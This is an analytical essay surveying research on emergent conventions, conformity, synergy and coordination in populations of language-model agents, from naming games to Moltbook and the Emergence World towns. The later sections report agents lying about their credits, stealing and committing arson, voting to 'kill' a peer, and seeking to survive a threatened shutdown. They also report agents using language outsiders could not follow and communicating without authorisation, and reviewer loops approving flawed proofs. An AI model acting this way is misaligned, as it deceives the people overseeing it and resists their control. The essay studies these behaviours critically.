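The naming game is a standard model of how a community comes to share a word. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had language models play it in populations of 24, each made up of copies of one model. A program picks two agents at random, and each chooses a letter from the same list of ten without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent's prompt lists its last five encounters, with both players' choices and the points. The prompt describes a two-player game without mentioning a population, and agents are rewarded only for matching their current partner.

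At first the agents rarely matched, because each new partner had a different history. Then one letter became more common than the others, and the whole population adopted it. This took about 15 rounds for three of the four models, where a round has as many encounters as there are agents. Populations of 200 also agreed on one letter.

Agreement alone is not very surprising, since agents that follow a few lines of code also reach it. In that simpler model, however, every letter is equally likely to win, while populations of language models settled on some letters much more often than others. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, populations settled on A because individual agents strongly preferred it before interacting. But some populations also favoured particular letters when their members had no such preference.

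### A preference that appears only in company

To find the source of this bias, the researchers cut the list to two letters, Q and M, and examined how a Llama 3.1 agent chose at each stage. With no history, it picked M 50.8% of the time in 10,000 trials, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. The figure was 48.7% after one encounter and 56.3% after two.

The change came from agents responding differently to histories that were identical except that the letters were swapped. An agent that had played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, chose M next 84.8% of the time. With the letters swapped, the agent chose Q only 45.1% of the time, though an unbiased agent would have chosen it 84.8% of the time. Agents with some experience therefore played M slightly more often, so their partners met it slightly more often, and the population drifted towards M.

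So the model was neutral only when it had no history. The tendency to favour M was in its weights from the start, but it appeared only after certain sequences of success and failure, which the agents created for each other. Someone who tested isolated agents with empty memories would miss it.

In a follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025; published in PNAS in 2026), Flint, Aiello and colleagues tested the models on every possible history. With two words and a memory of five encounters, there are 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 histories. The researchers recorded how likely a model was to choose each word after each history, then used these probabilities to simulate the game without running the model again. The simulations closely matched games between the models themselves.

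The experiments covered eleven pairs of words and four models, with 1,000 runs for each combination and 24 agents in each population. Many of the pairs concerned social groups, and the populations departed from their members' initial preferences in three ways. With "American" and "Mexican", Llama and GPT-4o agents started out leaning towards "Mexican", and their populations chose it even more often. With "White" and "African", the agents started out neutral, but the populations favoured "African". With "straight" and "gay", the agents started out leaning towards "straight", but the populations more often settled on "gay".

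The direction also depended on the model. Populations of Qwen and Phi settled on "her", while populations of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his", even though individual agents of all four models treated the two words almost identically.

### Why the number of agents matters

Larger populations were more predictable. In the smallest ones, chance can give either word an early lead that the agents then reinforce. If 24 neutral agents each choose at random, the share that picks a given word typically differs from half by about 10 percentage points, which can easily outweigh a slight bias in how they respond to each other. With 10,000 agents, the typical difference is half a point, so even a slight bias decides the result.

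As Flint and colleagues enlarged a population of GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100%. The population size at which one word always won ranged from two agents, for Llama with "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for Qwen with "Black" and "White". With "straight" and "gay", the reversal in Llama populations appeared only with six or more agents. NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen that took part in the work, points out that two populations of the same model can therefore reach opposite outcomes only because one is bigger. However, large Llama populations often failed to agree at all when choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more".

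These are real group effects, but anyone with the table of 1,365 probabilities can calculate them. Flint and colleagues did this for very large populations, using equations that track the share of agents with each history. This is weak emergence at most, because someone who knows only how an agent behaves alone would not expect the outcome, but could predict it after also learning how the agent responds to others.

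### Whether the models already knew the game

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, offer a simpler explanation of the original experiment. Social scientists have written a great deal about coordination games, and language models are trained on that writing. When Barrie and Törnberg showed the game's rules to 14 models, most identified it as a coordination game and identified repeating a successful choice as the best move. The agents might therefore have been reproducing behaviour described in their training data. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the program trims an agent's list of words to the last one that matched, which makes another match on that word more likely.

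In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli answer that the trimming rule is a standard part of the naming game. They also asked several models whether the prompt described one opponent or a population, and every answer was one opponent. An agent that believed this and stuck to its first successful letter would make agreement harder, because different pairs succeed with different letters.

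The original experiment contains better evidence against a memorised script. Once a population had agreed on a letter, the researchers added agents that always used the other one. When there were enough of these agents, the whole population switched. The share required ranged from 2% to 67% of the population, depending on the model and the letter, and some Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter without any added agents. An agent following the textbook advice would have kept using the established letter.

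Prior knowledge could still explain why agents repeat what works, and so part of the convergence, but not why they end up with M. However, the model also learned the asymmetry between M and Q in training, most likely from its data. The conventions therefore go beyond the written specification, since nobody asked for them, but they are not good evidence of anything beyond the training data. Barrie and Törnberg suggest testing models on a game that nobody has ever described, but admit that it would be hard to invent one worth studying.

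### The majority force

In the naming game, agents meet in pairs and see only their own history. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) studies agents that see everyone's current choice but remember nothing. Each agent starts with one of two meaningless opinions, k or z. The program picks an agent at random, shows it a list of all the others and their opinions, and asks which opinion it wants to support. The prompt does not ask it to agree with anyone.

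The state of the group is a single number, m, which is the number of agents supporting k minus the number supporting z, divided by the size of the group. It is 1 if everyone supports k, −1 if everyone supports z, and 0 if they are evenly split. The researchers measured how often an agent chose k at each value of m, and found that nearly all the models followed the same curve:

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

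Here tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The researchers call β the majority force, and it differs between models.

Suppose 30 agents out of 50 support k, so m is 0.2. If β is 0, an agent ignores the others and picks k half the time. It picks k 55% of the time if β is 0.5 and 77% of the time if β is 3. After every agent has chosen once this way, the average m will be about 0.10 if β is 0.5 and 0.54 if β is 3. The lead shrinks if β is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

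The same equation describes a simple model of a magnet, the Curie–Weiss model. Each atom points up or down and tends to line up with the average of all the others, while heat makes it flip at random. In this model, β is the inverse of the temperature. The magnet loses its magnetisation if it gets too hot.

A group can have a lasting majority without reaching full agreement. In a group that already agrees, each agent picks the other opinion with a probability of about e^(−2β), which is about 1.8% when β is 2. A group of 30 then has about 0.5 dissenters on average, so it is often unanimous. A group of 1,000 has about 18 and is practically never unanimous. Full agreement within a reasonable time therefore requires β to be greater than about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or roughly 1.7 for 30 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

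For most models, β also falls as groups get larger, so each model has a group size above which its agents effectively can't reach agreement. De Marzo and colleagues estimate this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, about 80 for GPT-4o and about 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tried. Models that did better on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, generally had higher limits.

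The evidence for the largest groups is thin because the measurements of how long agreement takes include only one run of 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the limits for current models may be quite different. One older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, didn't follow the curve and went against small majorities to some extent.

### Agreement is not yet intelligence

De Marzo and colleagues compare these limits with Dunbar's number, an estimate of how many stable relationships a person can maintain, usually between 150 and 300. The comparison favors the models, because an agent in the experiment only had to read a list and name a letter, whereas maintaining a relationship requires remembering who somebody is and how they have behaved. ScienceAlert, which reported the study's publication in *Science Advances*, notes that the findings don't show that the agents understood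 one another, learned from one another or intended to cooperate. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that agents might not yet be able to work together on complex tasks, and that the results show only that "a basic ingredient" is in place.

The same equation describes magnets, so following the average of one's neighbours is not by itself evidence of intelligence. The agents' task also had no right answer, so the experiment could not show whether they would resist a majority that was wrong. A strong majority force would help a group settle quickly on a shared file format but might hurt it when one member had found a mistake that the rest had missed.

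A later study shows how this can happen. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, replaced the meaningless opinions with 100 pairs that mean something, such as renewable energy and fossil fuels, and tested nine models. They added a term h for the model's own leaning:

P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

With β = 2 and h = 0.1, an agent in an evenly divided group picks its preferred opinion 60% of the time. If all the others support the opposite opinion, it picks its preferred one only 2.7% of the time. Such a group would reach its members' preferred opinion from an even start, but could stay on the other one if it started there.

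Groups of Gemma 3, a Google model, behaved this way when the question was how to classify people by gender. From an even split, they always moved towards self-identification. When 90% of the agents initially supported classification by biological sex, almost every group kept that position. On energy, the model's own leaning towards renewables was strong enough that groups always returned to supporting them. More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the range where Gemma groups could get stuck on the opinion their members leaned against. The study's term for such a group is "misaligned", which applies whether or not the members' leaning is a good one.

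The researchers also added 35 agents that never changed their minds to a group of 50, then removed them. The group had switched sides and did not switch back. De Marzo and colleagues describe this as collective memory without individual memory, because no agent remembers anything from one choice to the next. The memory is in the list of every agent's current opinion, which the program stores and shows to whichever agent chooses next. Magnets have the same property, so a needle stays magnetised after the magnet is removed. De Marzo and colleagues also warn that small numbers of hostile agents could tip a group, although the 35 agents added here were a large number relative to the group of 50.

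### Measuring what only the whole carries

Groups of models can show consensus, tipping points and this kind of memory, but so can a piece of iron. To test whether a group is more than the sum of its parts, researchers need to measure what the whole contains that the parts lack. Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that researchers should use partial information decomposition, a method that Williams and Beer proposed in 2010.

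The method divides the information that several sources carry about a target. Unique information is available from one source and not from the others. Redundant information is available from any of them, and synergistic information only from several together. For two sources, X₁ and X₂, and a target Y,

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = unique₁ + unique₂ + redundant + synergistic

The standard example of synergy is exclusive or (XOR), which outputs 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same.

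| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If both inputs are fair coin tosses, learning that the first is 0 leaves the output equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each input alone therefore carries 0 bits about the output, but together they determine it, which is 1 bit. None of that bit is unique or redundant information, so all of it is synergistic. If both inputs were copies of the output instead, the bit would be entirely redundant.

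In a group of agents, the sources are the members and the target is something about the group's future. Riedl and Rosas give a practical criterion for this case. Let V be some signal that describes the whole group, such as its total error, and let Xₖ be the state of member k. Then calculate

Ψ = I(V now; V later) − Σ I(Xₖ now; V later), summed over all members

A positive score means that the group's present state predicts its future better than all the members' separate predictions added up.

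Two agents might each hold a 0 or a 1, with V recording whether the values match. At every step, a program randomly redraws both values without changing whether they match. V then predicts its own future perfectly, while neither agent's value alone helps predict it, so Ψ is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit. If three agents instead hold the same random 0 or 1, which never changes, and V is that value, each agent's value predicts V perfectly, so Ψ is 1 − 1 − 1 − 1 = −2 bits.

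Redundancy can therefore push the score below zero even in a group that has synergy, so a negative score doesn't rule synergy out. A positive score is still evidence of synergy.

### Guessing a number together

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied these measures to groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. Each agent names a whole number, and the group succeeds when the ten numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, don't see each other's guesses and don't know the group's size. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

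The task is hard for agents that all behave alike. Suppose the target is 203 and ten agents each guess 20. The total is 200, which is too low. If they all go up by one, the total is 210, which is too high, and if they all come back down, they can repeat this cycle forever. To reach the target, three agents have to go up by one while the other seven stay at 20, but nobody can tell them which three should move.

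Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, the agents received only the rules. In the second, each also received a persona with a name, occupation, personality and values. In the third, they received personas and an instruction to consider what the other agents might do and how their own guesses would affect the result.

Riedl found signs of synergy in all three conditions, though they were faint in any single group. On the practical criterion, only about 3.5% of groups passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, fewer than the roughly 5% expected by chance. The evidence comes from combining all the groups, which gave a very strong result, and from the typical score, which was above zero in every condition after correction for bias.

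The conditions differed in how stable the groups were. Riedl measured how much information the current guesses of three agents contained about the group's next error. In the first two conditions the guesses contained no detectable information, so the groups were not settling into any pattern. In groups whose members had been told to think about the others, the guesses contained a significant amount. The agents in these groups also differed from each other most consistently, and some regularly guessed higher than others. Their written reasoning often drew on their personas. One agent, for example, cited its experience of corralling cattle.

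This looks like a group with roles and a common direction, but Riedl concludes that the agents had mostly aligned themselves with the feedback they all received. The group's stability did not come from especially complex interactions, since three agents together predicted the group's error no better than the best pair among them.

Synergy and redundancy predicted whether a group would find the number only in combination, and each made the other's benefit about 27% larger on the statistical scale Riedl used. He interprets redundancy as alignment on a shared goal and synergy as members making different contributions. A group needs both because ten agents that all move together overshoot, and ten that move independently never settle.

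That account of the task is sensible, but the effect was modest and success rates did not differ significantly across the three conditions. The instruction therefore made groups look more integrated without measurably improving their overall performance. A separate analysis suggested that it helped indirectly by raising synergy, but the result fell just short of the usual standard of evidence. Riedl also acknowledges that he did not compare the groups with a single agent. The most integrated groups owed their integration partly to an instruction he had written, so that integration was less their own invention than the conventions in the naming game were.

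Llama 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 succeeded about as often as GPT-4.1, while the much smaller Llama 8B mostly kept overshooting. Some Qwen3 agents got stuck endlessly trying to infer the other agents' reasoning.

### Problems with the measure

The data alone do not determine a partial information decomposition. With two sources, the data fix how much information each source carries by itself and how much the two carry together. Those are three quantities, but the decomposition has four terms, so somebody has to choose a formula for one of them, usually redundancy. Mathematicians have proposed many formulas, and some of the properties they want a formula to have are incompatible.

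The choice of redundancy formula can produce synergy between agents that never interact. A common formula sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the amounts of information that the two sources each carry about the target. Suppose two agents each repeat their own last choice, which was an independent coin toss, and the target is the pair of choices they will make next. Each agent carries 1 bit about that pair, and together they carry 2. The formula gives 1 bit of redundancy, although the agents have no information in common. That leaves no unique information and 1 bit of synergy.

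This matters because one of Riedl's tests, which he calls emergence capacity, uses exactly this kind of target. Both of the redundancy formulas he used give this answer. He guards against false alarms mainly by comparing each score with scores from shuffled data. One kind of shuffling preserves each agent's own behaviour over time and breaks only its timing relative to the others, which should expose a false alarm like this one. He also writes that the formula above makes his estimates of synergy more conservative because it tends to overestimate redundancy. For two sources, the equation implies the opposite. An extra bit of redundancy takes a bit from each unique term, so synergy has to rise by a bit to keep the total the same.

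The decomposition is also impractical for large groups. It has four terms for two sources, 18 for three and nearly eight million for six, so nobody can carry it out in full for a group of ten. Riedl looked at pairs and triplets instead, which can miss synergy that involves more members. Estimates from short records also tend to show information that isn't there. To limit this error, he sorted the guesses into two categories, high and low, which discards most of their detail.

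Finally, the theory leaves researchers to decide what counts as a part, which target matters and how far ahead to look. Riedl and Rosas accept this and recommend checking whether a result holds under different choices. They regard the method mainly as a way to state clearly what a claim of emergence means, even where nobody can calculate it exactly.

### A synergistic core inside one network

Riedl and Rosas describe a study in which Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues applied the method to the components of single language models instead of separate agents. They treated each attention head as a part and recorded how strong its output was at every word. In models that send each word through only a few of many specialised modules, they did the same with the modules. They then estimated synergy and redundancy for every pair of parts.

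Pairs in the middle layers were mostly synergistic, and pairs in the early and late layers were mostly redundant. This pattern appeared in several families of models, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3, but not in untrained networks, so training had produced it. Switching off the synergistic heads harmed performance on complex tasks more than switching off the redundant ones. Reinforcement learning also brought larger gains when it adjusted the synergistic parts, but training on examples did not.

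The definitions alone explain part of the damage from switching off heads. If two heads carry the same information, removing one loses little, and if the information exists only in their combination, removing either loses all of it. The measurements also cover only the strength of each head's output, not its content. But the contrast with untrained networks shows that training can organise parts to work jointly without anyone specifying which parts or how. By this measure, a single network can already have synergy among its parts, so finding synergy in a group of models does not show that the group has something a single model lacks.

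### Synergy without intelligence

Synergy cannot be sufficient for intelligence, whatever formula one uses to measure it. An XOR gate needs only a handful of transistors, yet it has as much synergy as its one bit of output allows. The two agents whose values a program keeps either matching or different also pass the practical criterion, even though they don't choose anything. Nobody would call either system intelligent. Riedl and Rosas claim only that a system is emergent if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for its task, and Riedl says that synergy does not imply sophisticated cognition or consciousness.

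Synergy may be necessary for a group to be more than the sum of its members, but a group can outperform its best member without it. If one agent knows where a film's director was born and another knows who composed the music, the pair can answer a two-part question that neither could answer alone. Each piece of information is unique to one agent. Kilov's archipelago of experts could work the same way, with very little synergy between its modules.

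Synergy also doesn't have to involve anything new. Riedl and Rosas consider a person who knows something useful but mentions it only when an AI prompts them. On their account this counts as synergy by definition, because the knowledge affects the result only when the two work together. The same would hold for two language models if a message from one led the other to use something it had learned in training but would not have used alone. The group would have made better use of its members' existing knowledge than they did separately, without adding to it.

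## Observation of agents left to work together

The population experiments gave agents one small choice at a time, under rules the researchers controlled. Agents in ordinary use write programs, search the web and message each other for days or months, sometimes in large numbers, and they encounter situations nobody planned. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the AI Village, which had started over a year earlier with four agents that had a shared goal, memory files and a group chat. According to Exame's *Agentes de IA passam a se comunicar em 'língua própria'* (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated without authorisation, and about 700 of them worked together on tasks nobody had assigned, in a case that came to light in July 2026.

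Observation is much less useful for explaining behaviour than for finding it. Researchers usually have no matching set of agents that worked alone, so they can't tell what the interaction contributed. Many of the events happen only once. People also write the agents' instructions and may step in while the agents work, often without leaving a record, so behaviour that seems to come from the group may have come from a person.

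### A team of agents for mathematicians

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Google built to help mathematicians with their research. The user and an agent called the project coordinator agree on a research question and a list of goals, and the coordinator then starts a separate line of work for each goal. Each line has its own coordinator, which can pass jobs to agents that search the literature, write code or attempt proofs. All the agents save their work in shared files and send each other messages. Reviewer agents check each report, and a coordinator can't mark its work complete until every reviewer approves. The agents run on standard Gemini models with no special training, and the engineers added the hierarchy, the tools and the rules.

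The mathematicians who tried the system contributed a good deal more. Marc Lackenby gave it an open problem about finite groups, a kind of algebraic structure. The problem is whether every finite group has a description that would define an infinite group if any one condition were dropped. One line of work had produced some suggestive examples and was about to end when a reviewer noticed a method that might prove the answer was yes. The coordinator took up the method and wrote a proof, but a reviewer found a gap in it. Lackenby read the criticism, realised he knew how to fill the gap, and told the system, which then wrote a complete proof.

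This is a good example of agents making progress by talking to each other, because the method came up during the review. But nobody ran the same problem with a single agent that reviewed its own work, which might have found the method too. The proof also needed an expert who could see that a failed attempt contained a clever idea. Another user, G. Bérczi, began by giving the system a note that described his problem, known methods, and a possible direction from his work with an earlier program. Zheng and colleagues chose these cases to show what the system can do, and they acknowledge that other users found it less effective.

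They also tested the system without help from mathematicians, on the original version of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 problems that professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote as short research projects. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, entered the problems itself, so the developers never saw them. The system solved 23 of the 48 problems that had not been made public as examples, or 48%, a record at the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it is based on, had scored 19%.

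The organisation of the system clearly made a large difference, since it required no new training, but it is unclear how much of the 29-point gain came from having several agents. The system had up to 48 hours for each problem and could generate unlimited text, while Epoch AI's standard test for single models has a strict limit. It also had better tools. In a separate set of problems, it solved one about tilings by converting it into a form that an existing solver program could handle, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could run code, attempted a purely theoretical solution, which was far harder. One agent with the same tools, files and time might have done as well as the team, and the equal-budget comparisons give some reason to expect this.

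When an agent could not repair a flawed argument, repeated rounds of review occasionally changed it until the reviewers could no longer find the flaw, even though it was still there. In other cases the agents never agreed, and their reasoning got worse with every round. Unanimous approval is therefore weaker evidence that an argument is sound than it looks, especially when the author and the reviewers are versions of the same model.

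### Research without an expert in the loop

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) involved experts only at the end. They took the main questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each one to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, additional computing power for experiments, and web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for the conference, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

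The agents did all the engineering without help, but their judgement was poor. They suggested directions close to the ones the authors had taken, then ruled them out after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues had told the agents to get their drafts reviewed by other AI systems, including a helper agent. In dozens of rounds, these reviews never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the researchers later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They had the right information but it helped them little, and more messages would not obviously solve that problem. Google's system deals with it by not letting an agent finish, but this also pushes agents towards arguments whose flaws the reviewers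 can't see.

Two papers is a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and they may have preferred their own approach. However, nearly all the same failures appeared when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. Each test used one main agent rather than a team, which might have done better. Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models.

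The two studies are less contradictory than they seem. A FrontierMath problem has a definite answer that someone has already decided is worth finding. Lackenby's problem was open, but he judged which attempts were worth pursuing. The agents that worked on the NeurIPS questions made poor choices when they had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site much like Reddit where only AI agents may post, opened in late January 2026. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) puts the number of registered agents at over two million. No experiment in this field has involved nearly as many, and some observers took the site as a sign that AI agents were about to advance rapidly. Researchers who examined the posts were more doubtful. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) finds that short chains of contacts connect the agents,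 as they do people, but suggests that the site may be a "thin simulacrum" of human behaviour online, with little sustained conversation.

The best evidence that the agents influence each other comes from *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 of them for a month. Agents posted more after one of their posts had received many upvotes, and what they wrote then drifted away from the character they had been given. Communities developed their own habits, and members objected when somebody broke them. Discussions that opened with hostile posts had more conflict in later replies. By contrast, *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that agents hardly ever argue, rarely return each other's attention and cast votes that carry little information.

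Both could be right. *MoltNet* also reports that agents tend to drop a quarrel instead of escalating it. A language model that replies to an angry discussion has the angry posts in its input, so it may match their tone without any lasting change. The link with upvotes is harder to interpret, because whatever made an agent popular, such as new instructions from its owner, could also have made it post more. Few posts can have had much effect through votes, since *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a study in which the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes.

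Moltbook keeps its agents' posts, but a post can affect only the agents that read it. *Form Without Function* describes agents with no persistent memory of their own, in communities that barely keep to a topic. The stored posts, though numerous, therefore probably give the agents little shared memory.

Moltbook's rules exclude human users from the exchanges, and *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* states that none take part, but people still set up the agents and tell them what to do. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), many of the agents work elsewhere as personal assistants or programmers, and linking an agent to its human operator is optional. A post may therefore carry no record of who runs the agent or whether that person asked for the post.

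*Form Without Function* partly avoids this problem by examining what happened when the agents' instructions changed. Strict limits changed their behaviour overnight, including how much they posted, commented and upvoted. Gentler guidance had little effect. The flattering tone and uniform vocabulary stayed the same throughout, which suggests that they came from the models. On this evidence, most of what looked like social life came from the instructions people had written, and most of the rest came from training.

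Researchers can keep better records if they build the society themselves. *AIvilization v0* (2026) describes a simulated economy that let people steer the agents and recorded when they did. The agents' profiles changed more in the short term when people steered them more often, so an observer without that record could easily mistake people's influence for that of other agents.

### Emergence World

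Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergence World* that the company Emergence AI left agents together in simulated towns. Each town had ten agents with roles such as engineer or conflict mediator, more than 40 places to visit and over 120 tools. The agents kept diaries, a record of events and notes on their relationships. They could propose new rules, which passed with 70% of the vote, and they died if they ran out of energy. The rules forbade theft, violence, arson and deception.

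In each of four towns, all ten agents ran on a single model, and a fifth town had a mix of the four models. The simulation lasted 15 days. The researchers ran each set-up "several times" and published figures from one representative run per set-up. The table shows how many agents survived and what share of their actions were punches, thefts or arson.

| Model | Survivors out of 10, own town | Violations, own town | Violations, mixed town |
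|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0% | 0.04% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The towns had the same rules but turned out very differently, and Akkil and colleagues say the general pattern held when they repeated the runs. This is decent evidence that the models' training matters a great deal, and it shows that instructions do not fully determine behaviour. Even the Claude agents, which never attacked anyone in their own town, told others 18 times that they had run out of credits when the records showed they had some left.

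Akkil and colleagues also think that an agent picks up the norms of those around it, because the Grok agents behaved much better in the mixed town and the Claude agents slightly worse. The Claude result rests on three violations in 8,168 actions, all by one agent, so it could easily be chance. Grok's drop in violations is large, but it compares three agents with ten that had a wider range of roles and died within four days.

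The explanation is also too flexible. Akkil and colleagues credit the improvement in the Grok agents to a law-abiding majority, yet elsewhere they describe the Claude agents in the same town as living among a majority that broke the rules, though two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 violations. Akkil told Shaastra that an agent that receives a hug tends to hug others within the next hour, and that crime spreads in the same way. But agents in the same place witness the same events, so timing alone can't show that one agent's behaviour caused another's. Akkil and colleagues warn against reading their observations as causal claims.

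Emergence has a commercial interest in these results. It builds agents and the systems that coordinate them for businesses, as Tech Monitor reports. It used the results to argue that safeguards inside a model are not enough. The results could still be right, but this interest is a reason to want someone else to repeat them.

### Words that outsiders could not follow

The company released Emergence World 2 in September 2026. La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* describes a 16-day experiment with eight towns of ten agents each. Seven towns each used a different newer model, and the eighth used a mixture. Unless the company repeated the runs, a difference between two towns could be due to chance. The study has not yet been peer reviewed.

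In several towns the agents developed expressions that the researchers struggled to understand. At the peak, the researchers could not follow about 55% of messages in the Gemini town and 50% in the GPT town, while the figure for Qwen and Mistral almost always stayed below 5%. Some phrases had a clear meaning. In the GPT town, a "clean null" was a confirmed absence of some signal, which agents then used as evidence. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, points out that nobody had told the agents to invent terms or rewarded them for it. Agents in the naming game earned points for matching, so the experiments had not shown that new terms could arise without a reward.

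According to Exame, Satya Nitta, who runs Emergence, said there was clear evidence that the agents were trying to be less transparent. Difficult language is weak evidence of that. Doctors and sailors also talk in ways outsiders cannot follow, because they share a history and want to be brief. The evidence would be stronger if the agents wrote obscurely only when they thought people were reading.

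The researchers also provoked some of the most alarming behaviour. Barkley (2026) reports in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* that they exposed the agents to phishing attacks and false information, and that some agents voted to "kill" another after accepting claims they had not checked. Agents that believed people might end the experiment looked for ways to survive. According to a Bulgarian news report, *Нова притеснителна симулация*, the researchers had planted a false story that lawmakers were preparing to close the agents' world. The agents' response depended on their training and their discussions with one another, but the researchers had specified the threat.

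### Whether a group with fixed weights can learn

No agent's weights changed in any of these groups, so one could object that each agent was the same network at the end as at the start and had learned nothing.

The usual reply is that messages and files can serve as memory. A network's output depends on its input as well as its weights, and a file can change the input. Suppose the one-weight network again has its weight fixed at 1.5, and a program saves each output and adds it to the next input. The first time the network receives a 2, it outputs 3. The second time, the program turns the 2 into 5 and the network outputs 7.5. The weight is the same, but the system as a whole responds differently because of the saved output.

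To find out whether a group learns to respond better, not just differently, researchers could give it a series of related tasks, keeping its files in one run and erasing them after every task in another. The weights would be identical, so any consistent difference in performance would come from the files. The two set-ups for ARC-AGI-3 came close to this test with a single system. GPT-6 Astra did much better when it kept its earlier reasoning as well as its notes.

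Google's mathematics system shows how a group of agents can improve while their weights stay fixed. Agents on one line of work write a library of code, and agents on a later one import it and build on it. The system also records failed attempts so that agents and users can try something else. The objection is therefore wrong if it means that a group with fixed weights cannot improve at anything. The designers supplied empty files, and what the agents put in them, like the weights, is not part of the written specification. Turing's distinction between fixed rules and rules of "ephemeral" validity fits this case as well as it fits training.

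The weights still determine how well an agent can use the files. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had a record of exactly what was wrong with their papers but could not use it to produce better research. In Emergence World, agents could write new tools and vote to make them available to everyone, but across all five towns they added only two, which they used nine times in total. A shared record can also preserve mistakes. Survivors in the mixed town voted to create a new member called Lux. Lux never appeared, but the system marked the proposal as carried out, and the survivors then spent several days preparing a welcome.

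This kind of memory does not require a group either, because one agent could keep the same files. A group has an advantage when its members can gather different information or work at the same time, and when they build on each other's work. There was some sign of this in the mixed town, where a Claude agent called Lovely published a statistical analysis of 2,110 recorded actions. It cited four earlier papers by agents in the town, one of them by the other Claude agent, and made four predictions for later checking. Akkil and colleagues call this a self-organised research programme, but they did not adopt its numbers. Lovely had certainly used what others wrote, but whether this added to the group's knowledge depends on whether the analysis was right.
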